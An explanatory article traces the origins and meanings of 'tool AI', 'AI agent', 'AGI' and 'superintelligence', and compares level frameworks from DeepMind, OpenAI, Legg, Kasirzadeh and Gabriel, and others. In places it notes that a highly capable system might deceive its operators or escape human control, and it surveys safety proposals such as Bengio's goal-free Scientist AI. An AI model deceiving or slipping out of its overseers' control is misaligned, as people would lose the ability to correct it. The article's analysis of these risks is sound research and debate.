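# From tool to agent to general AI to superintelligence: what the terms mean and whether they mark a real progression

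## The four terms and where they came from

Tool AI, AI agents, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are four kinds of artificial intelligence. A tool AI gives a person information or a plan and leaves the person to act on it. An AI agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, with little step-by-step direction. AGI usually means AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, though definitions differ considerably. Superintelligence, or ASI, means AI that far exceeds people, or large groups of experts, across nearly all such tasks. Writers and AI companies often present the four as successive stages in the technology's development.

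The four terms came from people working on separate problems over almost half a century, including a statistician, a philosopher and the co-founder of a charity evaluator. Nobody designed them as a set, and they didn't appear in the order they are now listed. The idea of superintelligence is the oldest of the four, and the name "tool AI" is the newest.

### Superintelligence

In 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control, according to a timeline in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined a machine as "ultraintelligent" if it could "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of even the cleverest person (as quoted on organism.earth). Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good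 expected such a machine to design better ones.

Much of the paper was about the brain, because Good thought designers would have to understand human thought better before they could build an ultraintelligent machine. He guessed that the first one would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which is a fair description of what researchers build now. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000, but no one did.

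The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He meant this to cover social skills and wisdom as well as scientific creativity. The definition leaves open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it is conscious, but it excludes organisations such as companies and the scientific community. Bostrom argued that although these can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The term reached a wide public when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a best-seller in 2014, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015).

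### Agents

Computer scientists have spoken of agents since the 1970s without agreeing on a meaning, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents*. The best-known definition comes from a textbook chapter, *Intelligent Agents* (Russell and Norvig, 1995), which defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A person has eyes and hands, a robot has cameras and motors, and a piece of software takes in and puts out strings of bits. The definition is so wide that Russell and Norvig counted a clock and the square-root function of a pocket calculator as simple agents. They did not consider this breadth a defect, because they meant the notion as a way of analysing systems, not of dividing the world into agents and everything else.

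Others wanted to separate agents from ordinary programs. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) objected that if input counts as sensing and output counts as acting, every program is an agent. They proposed a stricter test, under which an autonomous agent senses its environment and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in ways that affect what it will sense later. A payroll program fails because its output does not normally change its later input and because it runs once and stops. A spell checker run on a finished document usually fails too, but one that corrects text as a person types might pass. Franklin and Graesser admitted that a thermostat passes as well. They thought any concept applied to the real world would have fuzzy edges.

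The companies that now sell agents have not agreed on a definition either. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, under which a language model directs its own processes and its use of tools. Neither definition would include a clock, but OpenAI's depends on whether the system works independently and for whom, while Anthropic's depends on who decides the steps.

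### Artificial general intelligence

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud warned that self-replicating molecular factories, or an arms industry that advanced AI had fully automated, would make a confrontation between roughly equal powers unstable. He used the term for AI that could run such an industry. It would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and serve in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that otherwise needs a human intelligence. It had to be able to replace people in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle, but it did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious.

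The first person known to have written of AGI also doubted that AI would pause at the human level. Computers do not tire, and their owners can copy them instead of schooling each one for twenty years, so a computer that reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass it. He expected real systems to take varied and unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

The term caught on through a separate coinage. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin in about 2002. Its provisional title was "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and the AI researcher Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He had rejected the rival term "strong AI", partly because it implied that existing systems were weak and partly because philosophers already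 used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. He thought the new term had faults too, because no real intelligence is totally general and each is better at some problems than at others.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates the suggestion to 2001. It also reprints both early definitions, which differ enough that a system could have met one and failed the other. The book's definition required a reasonable degree of self-understanding and "autonomous self-control", and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was created. Gubrud's required only that the system could do the work. The 2026 paper's quotation from Gubrud lacks the phrase "industrial or military", so it reads as more neutral than the definition in the web version of his paper.

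### Tool AI

"Tool AI" came last, from an argument about safety. In May and June 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, corresponded with the programmer Jaan Tallinn about the Singularity Institute, an organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. In the published exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Karnofsky sketched what he called a "Google Maps AGI", a short program that predicts the outcome of each possible action and scores the outcomes by what the user wants. Its last step is to report the best action, though it could instead have been to carry that action out. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern dates the phrases "tool mode" and "tool AGI" to Karnofsky's discussion of this exchange in July 2011.

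Karnofsky defined the distinction more formally the next year, in a critique of the institute that a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. A tool and an agent both start by calculating the action A that would maximise some parameter P, given data D. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while the agent executes A. Karnofsky thought the tool was far safer, but others soon disputed this.

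By "tool", however, he meant an AGI running in tool mode, not a primitive system. According to the entry on the term at LessWrong, a discussion site, it generally refers to AGI. "Tool" originally named one of two ways to run a system of any level of ability, and only later came to look like the lowest stage of a progression.

### Models, harnesses and three ways in which systems differ

Most of the systems now under discussion have a language model at the centre. A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, a word or a piece of a word at a time. Developers train it by adjusting a very large set of numbers until its predictions fit an enormous amount of text, and they usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Musser explained in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) that predicting text well requires considerable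 knowledge of the world as well as grammar, which is why a model trained on this one task can help with so many others.

A model on its own only produces output. To do more, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools and memory, runs its actions and returns the results. The harness sends the model a goal and a list of available tools. The model writes a request, such as one to open a file. The harness opens the file and adds the contents to the model's next input, and the model writes another request. This loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost. Russell and Norvig expressed this division of labour as "agent = architecture + program", in which the architecture brings percepts to the program and carries its choices to the effectors. In today's agents, the model fills most of the program's role and the harness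 fills much of the architecture's.

Systems built this way can differ in autonomy, which is how far a system acts without a person directing or approving each step. This is now the common meaning of the word, but Russell and Norvig mentioned it only in a footnote, as "not under the immediate control of a human". They called a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience, rather than its built-in knowledge, determines its behaviour.

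Generality is the range of tasks a system can do, and performance is how well it does them, usually compared with people. In Musser's examples, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general even though they could barely put a sentence together.

### One model, three uses

Suppose that an online shop has charged some of its customers twice, and that its programmer turns to a language model for help.

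The programmer might use it as a chat adviser. She describes the bug and pastes in some code, and the model replies with a likely cause and a suggested fix. She edits the code and runs the tests herself. If they fail, she gives the model the error message.

She might instead run the model as a coding agent. A harness gives it access to the shop's code and a place to run tests, and she gives it one instruction, to find out why customers are paying twice and fix the problem. The model searches the code and tries a fix. When the harness returns a failed test, the model reads it and tries another fix. An hour later she reviews the result.

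Or she might run a team of agents. The harness starts several copies of the model. One splits up the job, another reproduces the bug, others read separate parts of the code, and one tries to break the proposed fix before she sees it.

The model is the same set of numbers throughout. The harness, the permissions, the number of copies, the amount of computing and the programmer's part in the work all changed. Autonomy rose between the chat adviser and the coding agent, but much less between the coding agent and the team, because in both of those cases the programmer sets the goal at the start and checks the work at the end.

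Performance is harder to judge. The model has no more knowledge of payment software as an agent than as an adviser, but the agent can detect that its first idea was wrong, so the whole job may well go better. Burnell and colleagues find this awkward for anyone who measures intelligence, because the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became cleverer when handed a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system because developers often do not disclose its parts, the parts may be hard to separate, and a score for the model alone would not show how the product performs in use.

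The agent could be more or less general than the adviser. It can finish jobs that the adviser can only describe, but a harness built for code may be of little use for anything else.

The team also raises the question of what to count as one system. Franklin and Graesser faced this question in 1996 with Sumpy, a program that tidied a computer's files. One part moved through the directories, another compressed files, another made backups, and a fourth put the whole program to sleep when the computer was busy. They concluded that Sumpy was both an agent and a group of agents. If a large team of copies outperforms any human expert, someone who follows Bostrom has to decide whether the team is a single intellect or something more like a company.

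As of December 2026, people use leading models in all these ways. The strongest public models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, advise on almost any subject. As agents, they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and teams of agents take on larger projects directed by a few people. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and has settled famous open problems in mathematics. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September, the company said AGI might have arrived or be imminent. Goertzel told Musser that Astra did only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

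### Stages and speed

Arguments about the path from tools to superintelligence often treat two separate questions as one. The first is whether the terms describe real stages, which would require systems to reach them in a regular order and each stage to bring new abilities or dangers. The second is whether systems move from one to the next gradually or suddenly.

Whether the stages are real and how abruptly AI moves between them are separate questions. Childhood and adulthood are real stages of life, though people pass between them slowly. The shop's programmer could turn her chat adviser into a coding agent in an afternoon by installing a harness, which would abruptly change what the software does without changing the model. Over the following year, new models might improve steadily without becoming a different kind of thing on any particular date. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary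 point". He may be right, but AI could still pass it very fast.

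## The view that the terms mark successive stages

People who see the terms as stages can still think that AI's ability rises smoothly, with some points along the way important enough to name. Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, writes of a "continuum of general intelligence" and also discusses the transition from AGI to superintelligence. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who suggested the term AGI, have each listed such points. The lists have much in common, but they put agents in quite different places.

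### Google DeepMind's levels

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed list of stages. Legg co-wrote this Google DeepMind paper, which has since been revised. Its list is modelled on the levels of driving automation, which had given people a clear way to discuss progress towards self-driving cars.

Morris and colleagues compared nine definitions of AGI and concluded that the term should depend on what a system can do, not how it does it. An AGI therefore need not be conscious, think as people do, have a body or be in use. It does need "metacognitive" skills, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help. They made a grid that grades systems on performance and generality, and in September 2023 they placed some well-known systems on it.

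| Performance level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson; the best language models at short essays and simple code | none yet |
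| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly; the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| 4: Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue at chess, AlphaGo at Go | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all people | AlphaFold at predicting protein structures; the game-playing programs AlphaZero and Stockfish | none yet; this would be superintelligence |

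The percentiles compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. A program that writes English is compared only with people who are literate and fluent in English, so even "Competent" requires more than matching a randomly chosen person.

A general system's rating depends on the level it reaches on most tasks, not on its best results. In 2023, ChatGPT was Competent at writing short essays, but Morris and colleagues rated it Emerging because it did worse at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right.

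A system's level then depends heavily on what "most" means. Suppose a system reaches the 99th percentile on six tasks out of ten and only the 30th on the other four. It is an Exceptional AGI, one step below superintelligence, if "most" means a bare majority, but it isn't even Competent if "most" means nine tasks in ten. Morris and colleagues declined to set a figure, though they expected it to be very high and probably below 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, rates the framework lower because the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further and because DeepMind has no fixed procedure for revising the levels. In 2026, Burnell and colleagues proposed a way of testing systems.

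The levels proposed by Morris and colleagues help explain how people can agree about what a system does and still disagree about whether it is an AGI. Two researchers who said in 2023 that language models were already AGIs had in mind roughly what Morris and colleagues call Emerging AGI. Legg's early definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, fits Competent AGI. In OpenAI's charter, the term means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is closer to Exceptional AGI.

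Autonomy has its own scale, on which Morris and colleagues also estimated what kind of AI would probably make each level practical.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | AI likely to make it practical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | the person does everything | sketching with a pencil | none |
| 1: Tool | the person controls the task and AI handles routine parts | a grammar checker | Competent narrow AI |
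| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when asked | summarising documents, generating code | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | the person and the AI work as equals | training against a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | AI leads; the person guides it or does parts of the task | scientific discovery with a protein-folding system | Expert AGI |
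| 5: Agent | AI acts with full autonomy | autonomous personal assistants (none yet in 2023) | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

In this scheme, tools and agents are near opposite ends of a scale of autonomy, while AGI and superintelligence are on a scale of capability. More capable models make more autonomy possible, but designers and users still decide how much to allow, so a company could build an AGI and never let it act alone. Morris and colleagues describe the two scales as correlated, but some critics treat them as independent.

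"Levels of AGI" predicts that the dangers will change from level to level. Below Expert AGI, most harm would probably come from people misusing AI, deliberately or by accident. Expert AGI would bring large job losses. Many of the extreme risks would appear at the top two levels, where a system that outperforms its operators at most things might deceive them.

### OpenAI's five stages and Legg's three

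Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI showed its staff a simpler list at a company-wide meeting in July 2024. The levels below come from Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), and details of the second and third levels come from Quartz.

1. Chatbots can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners can solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools to hand.
3. Agents can take actions on a user's behalf for several days.
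4. Innovators can help to invent things.
5. Organisations can do the work of an entire organisation.

OpenAI placed itself on the first level and close to the second. In a public post later that month, which the 311 Institute quotes, the company called the levels a work in progress. None of the five levels is called AGI.

Shane Legg described a scale from minimal AGI through full AGI to superintelligence in an interview summarised in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. He expected minimal AGI in roughly two years and full AGI three to six years after that. *From AGI to ASI*, a DeepMind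 report that Legg co-wrote, sets a much higher bar for superintelligence, which must outdo tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years, according to Wallstreetcn's *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告：从AGI到ASI,世界可能进入"连续爆炸"时代*.

Even Legg's colleagues don't always use "AGI" for the same point. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute, a platform for essays on AGI that Legg helps to direct, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. That is much closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal one.

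The lists disagree most sharply about agents. OpenAI puts them in the middle, before AI that helps to invent things. Morris and colleagues put them at the top of the autonomy scale. Legg makes agency part of the definition of minimal AGI.

Some of this difference comes from how people use the word "agent". The agent that Morris and colleagues describe needs no continuous oversight, behaves as people intend and consults them when appropriate, while OpenAI's only has to keep acting for several days. Legg's usage is broader still. Todd recalls in *Do we already have AGI?* that Legg and Marcus Hutter defined general intelligence in 2007 as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Under that definition, anything generally intelligent is already an agent.

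There is still disagreement over whether useful agents need general ability first. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that AGI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model can. If so, agents would come before AGI and be its components.

### Why name points on a smooth scale?

Todd accepts that generality and performance are both continuous and that any line between AGI and lesser systems is ultimately arbitrary. He still thinks the human level is the natural place to draw it, because the effects of AI change there. While AI can do less than people, people have to fill in the gaps, and AI makes them more productive, as other tools do. An AI that could do almost everything would be more like an addition to the labour force. Todd thinks this could lead to explosive economic growth, or to people losing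 control of events.

A steady rise in AI's ability can produce an abrupt change in what an employer needs. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks and AI learns to do them one at a time. After nine, the employer still needs a person. The tenth task may be no harder than the ninth, but once AI can do it, the employer no longer needs anyone for the job.

The change would probably be less abrupt across a whole economy, because different jobs would reach that point at different times. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) also notes that generality alone does not transform a society. The technology must keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to further innovations.

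Todd thinks AI might automate AI research before it can do most other jobs, and that this could soon lead to fully general AI. He therefore recommends more precise terms than AGI, such as the milestones of AI Futures, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. These are, in order, an AI that can do all of a leading project's coding, one that can do all of the project's research, one that far surpasses its best researcher, one that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task, and superintelligence. This sequence has a causal logic that OpenAI's list lacks, because an AI that does the coding or research would help build its successor.

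Another, simpler reason to expect an order is that later stages use the skills of earlier ones. An agent has to understand an instruction, work out what to do and then get many steps right in a row. If a single failure ruins the job, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step job only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to about 90%. A modest gain in reasoning can therefore turn a poor agent into a useful one. These figures are too pessimistic because real agents catch some of their own mistakes, but catching mistakes also takes reasoning.

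### One model on three lists

The online shop's programmer could move her model up OpenAI's list in an afternoon. If it only gives advice in a chat, it is a chatbot, or a reasoner if it is good enough at diagnosing the bug. If she adds a harness, it becomes an agent, at least for short jobs. If she runs several copies as a team, they start to look a little like an organisation, although they haven't invented anything, which is the previous stage on the list.

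Adding a coding harness to a model hardly changes its rating on DeepMind's performance scale, but it raises the model's autonomy from Consultant to something like Expert, where the AI leads and the person guides it. The harness makes almost no difference on Legg's list, because his stages depend on breadth of ability.

People disagree about where the best models of 2026 stand on these scales. When GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were current, Todd placed them at Emerging AGI. They knew more languages than any person and could do several hours of expert coding, but they were worse than almost anyone at managing a project longer than a couple of days. Agents have improved at long tasks since then. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there" (AGI Society, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026).

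Legg disagreed. He thought Astra fell short even of OpenAI's own definition, and he kept to his forecast of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report on his interview with the Financial Times. Demis Hassabis, who chairs DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years, according to Kanchwala in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

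### Whether the stages came in order

The order of DeepMind's performance levels follows from their definitions. A system that reaches the 90th percentile on most tasks has also reached the 50th, so Expert AGI cannot come before Competent AGI. OpenAI's levels don't contain one another this way, so their order could turn out to be wrong.

Chatbots, reasoners and agents did arrive roughly in that order. In September 2024, two months after the staff meeting, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Operator, an agent that could use a web browser, followed in January 2025. Hobbyists had already built agents in 2023 by connecting GPT-4 to tools, in programs such as AutoGPT, but these often got stuck repeating the same steps. Agents became much more useful after reasoners arrived, as one would expect from the argument about accumulating skills.

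Innovators fit the list less well. AlphaFold was helping scientists in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, although it could do only one thing. Among general systems, invention has overlapped with agency instead of following it. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, according to AGI Society's report. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests office automation. Scores on tests of different difficulty are not directly comparable, but Astra doesn't appear to have mastered acting before it began to invent.

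OpenAI also announced in September that an internal model stronger than Astra had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Astra then formalised and verified the proof. Nobody has yet shown an AI that can do all the work of an organisation.

The Navier–Stokes proof is also a problem for Legg's sequence. It is surely the kind of exceptional achievement he associates with full AGI, even though a proof is not a scientific theory, and it came when he thought even minimal AGI was still ahead. He could reply that each of his stages requires breadth, and that success in mathematics is little evidence of ability in the rest of human cognition. That defence works if a stage is a minimum level of ability across many tasks, but it also means we cannot use his stages to predict the order in which particular abilities, including dangerous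 ones, will arrive.

The 2023 estimates of when autonomy would become practical have had mixed success. Morris and colleagues thought AI would probably need to reach Expert AGI before it could lead work, and a higher level before it could be a full agent. By late 2026, coding agents were leading hours of work, though DeepMind's founders did not consider these systems AGI of any kind. Morris and colleagues had allowed for this, writing that uneven abilities might unlock more autonomy for the tasks a system is best at. But if a system can be an agent in software and little more than a consultant elsewhere, its general level is a poor guide to how much it can do alone.

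## The view that autonomy, generality and performance are separate dimensions

Some researchers think systems like these coding agents are hard to place on a single scale because the familiar terms combine at least three properties that can vary separately: autonomy, generality and performance. "Tool" and "agent" mainly describe autonomy, "AGI" mainly describes generality, and "superintelligence" adds very high performance. If they are right, moving from one term to the next is partly a design choice, and a system can advance a lot in one dimension without advancing in another.

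### Four dimensions and four systems

Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel develop this idea in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They compared seven definitions of an AI agent, from Russell and Norvig's to recent ones written with language models in mind, and drew four properties from them: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is the ability to perceive an environment and change it. Goal complexity is how difficult a goal the system can pursue, including whether it can break the goal into parts and balance one aim against another. Each property has levels from 0 to 5, and the autonomy levels follow those for self-driving cars.

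| Level | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | acts only as a person dictates | observes only | has no goal | can do no task |
| 1 | does one task alone; a person directly oversees the rest | minor effects in a simulation | pursues one goal directly | one task, such as a single game |
| 2 | does a range of tasks; a person must stay ready to take over | minor effects through people, or substantial ones in a simulation | pursues one goal through a more complex series of actions | a set of closely related tasks |
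| 3 | does most tasks alone; a person helps with critical decisions | minor physical effects, substantial effects through people, or near-full control of a simulation | splits a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | several fields that need different mental abilities |
| 4 | does every task alone in certain circumstances; a person oversees the others | substantial physical effects, or near-full control through people | balances and orders many subgoals, some of them hard | most fields of human thought |
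| 5 | does every task without oversight | near-full control of a physical environment | sets its own goals and interprets vague ones | every human cognitive task |

Efficacy depends on how much a system can change its environment and on what kind of environment it is. A system that only recommends trades has less efficacy than one that executes them, even if both would pick the same trades. The scheme is less clear about agents that act online, such as one that moves money or edits a live website. These agents do not need a person to carry out their actions, but the actions are not physical, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have no separate category for them.

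They then rated four systems: AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program; ChatGPT-3.5, an early version of OpenAI's chatbot; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model here given tools such as control of a web browser; and Waymo, a self-driving car.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
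| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

If AI moved along a single line, then of any two systems, one would score at least as high as the other on every dimension. This is true of only three of the six pairs these four systems make. Claude with tools equals or beats both AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 on every dimension, and Waymo beats AlphaGo on every dimension. In the other three pairs (AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, Waymo and ChatGPT-3.5, and Waymo and Claude), the more autonomous system is less general.

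AlphaGo chose its own moves in a match years before anyone had a useful chatbot, but it could only play Go. It beat the best human players, yet a mediocre Go program would have the same profile because the scheme has no score for performance. To describe AlphaGo properly, we would need to add something like DeepMind's performance levels as a fifth dimension.

ChatGPT-3.5 is almost AlphaGo's opposite, since it could discuss nearly anything but needed a person to start each task and check the result. Waymo has the highest autonomy and efficacy of the four. It drives through traffic without a person at the wheel, although it did not develop from a chatbot and is not close to AGI.

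The move from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude with tools fits the usual sequence best, because it goes from a chatbot to something like an agent. Autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity each rise by one level, while generality stays the same. The two systems differ in both model and tools, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these caused the increases. A rating of Claude 3.5 without its tools would have helped. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect that one model's profile could vary hugely with its tools and environment.

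The scores also depend on judgement. AlphaGo got a 1 for efficacy because it could affect only the outcome of games and could not change the rules. But its complete mastery of the board might count as near-full control of a simulation, which would earn it a 3. The same three pairs would still fail the test with that score. Researchers disagree about how many dimensions there are. Lassiter and Bent use five, which include learning and consistency over time but not generality.

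### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make the strongest claim about autonomy. They define it as the extent to which developers design an agent to run without its user's involvement, so developers can set an agent's autonomy without changing its abilities. They name their five levels after the user's role, and illustrate them with an imagined agent that has the same model, tools and request at every level. The user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

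1. As an operator, the user plans the work and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and offers to complete lines of code.
2. As a collaborator, the user edits the agent's plan and divides the tasks with it. The user can take over any of the agent's work at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user gives advice while the agent leads. The agent asks which topics to explore further and whether its references are reliable. The user can pause it and ask for changes but may have no way to take over.
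4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it needs a password, gets stuck or is about to do something consequential. It picks a format for the report and asks only for a yes or no.
5. As an observer, the user can read a log of what the agent does and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

These names are easy to confuse with DeepMind's, which describe the AI's role. DeepMind's "Consultant" is an AI that works when asked, while in this scheme the consultant is a person whom a fairly independent AI asks for advice. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which rates agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts all five user-centred levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

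Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which they treat as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it could have high autonomy if it ran unsupervised in the background all day. An agent that had dozens of tools but consulted its user before each important step would have more agency and less autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that neither this work nor the related literature systematically explains how to build a system so that designers can adjust its autonomy or its agency.

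*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff at the oil company ExxonMobil rate a system on two five-level scales, one for what it can do and one for what the company lets it do. One system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It has capability level 4 because it can plan and complete the whole job, but it runs at permission level 3, where a person supervises and approves consequential actions. A badly managed repair could corrupt other data that depends on it.

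The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It has capability level 3 and permission level 2, so it can only advise. Engineers often can't check its conclusions against outside data, and nobody can undo a bad choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

These cases show that an organisation can keep a system's autonomy below what its abilities support, but not that it can raise autonomy just as freely. Zheng and colleagues treat capability as an upper limit on permitted autonomy, so a system at capability level 3 can have a permission level of 3 at most.

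A system with limited abilities can still be highly autonomous if its job is easy, as with a thermostat that runs unsupervised for years. Feng and colleagues likewise accept that a less capable agent can act alone on simple, well-defined tasks. But changing a system's permissions is not enough to give it high autonomy over a wide range of difficult tasks.

### Proposals that leave something out

If the dimensions are separate, developers might be able to provide most of what people want from advanced AI without building a system that is high on all of them. Three proposals describe different ways to do this.

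The engineer Eric Drexler set out an early version of this view, which he called Comprehensive AI Services, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He objected to the assumption that very capable AI must take the form of one agent with long-term goals. Companies mostly want particular jobs done, such as translating a document or designing a part, and a service can do each with limited resources and then stop. Drexler called the services "comprehensive" because they would include the service of developing new services. Together they could take on any task, including new ones, so general intelligence would be a property of the whole collection. They could also speed up AI research without any one system rewriting itself.

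Drexler's proposal would separate generality from autonomy by spreading generality across many systems. Since 2019 the industry has moved partly in the opposite direction, because a single language model now does work that one might have expected to need dozens of specialised services. But each call to such a model is still a limited job that ends when the model returns its output. The online shop's team of agents somewhat resembles Drexler's arrangement, except that every agent is a copy of the same general model.

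The physicist Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. (His "intelligence" is close to what performance means here.) A system with one or two of the three can remain a tool, such as a protein-folding program, which is extremely good at something narrow, or a self-driving car, which is autonomous but only drives. A system with all three could replace people in general, and Aguirre thinks they would struggle to control it. He proposes that governments regulate systems more strictly the more of these properties they combine, and limit the computing power that goes into the largest systems.

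A rule against combining all three properties has a weak point, because autonomy is easy to add to a model that already has the other two. Training a strong general model takes a great deal of money and computing, but the shop's programmer made hers much more autonomous in an afternoon. The rule would therefore have to cover what customers do with a model as well as what its developer trains.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into three "pillars": affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others), and intelligence (the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it). They argue that the dangers they fear require all three, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control. A self-driving car, for example, is relatively safe because its intelligence is narrow.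 Their proposed "Scientist AI" would have broad intelligence but no goals, and would only answer questions by giving probabilities.

The Scientist AI proposed by Bengio and colleagues would have two parts. A world model would produce possible explanations of the data, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit well. An inference machine would then estimate how likely an answer is by averaging over the explanations. If two explanations were equally good and only one implied that a drug was harmful, the system should report a substantial risk instead of assuming that one of them is correct. It would also have to distinguish "someone wrote that X is true" from "X is true", because otherwise it might learn to imitate people, including their goals. Bengio and colleagues hope to use it for scientific research and to block dangerous actions by other AI agents.

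*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives a formal argument for the safety of such a predictor. Its central condition is that training must never reward the predictor for what its answers cause to happen in the world. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training begins, in any group of predictors that fit the training objective about equally well. Let C be the most that training could multiply that share. The probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, that probability would be at most one in a million.

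The proof takes only a few lines, but it is hard to show that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny because serious harm would need many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot would have to wrongly approve 100 risky replies to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. The theorem doesn't assume independence, though, and errors with a common cause would not be independent. In practice, nobody can calculate C or R directly. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one group, but failing to find them would not prove the claim.

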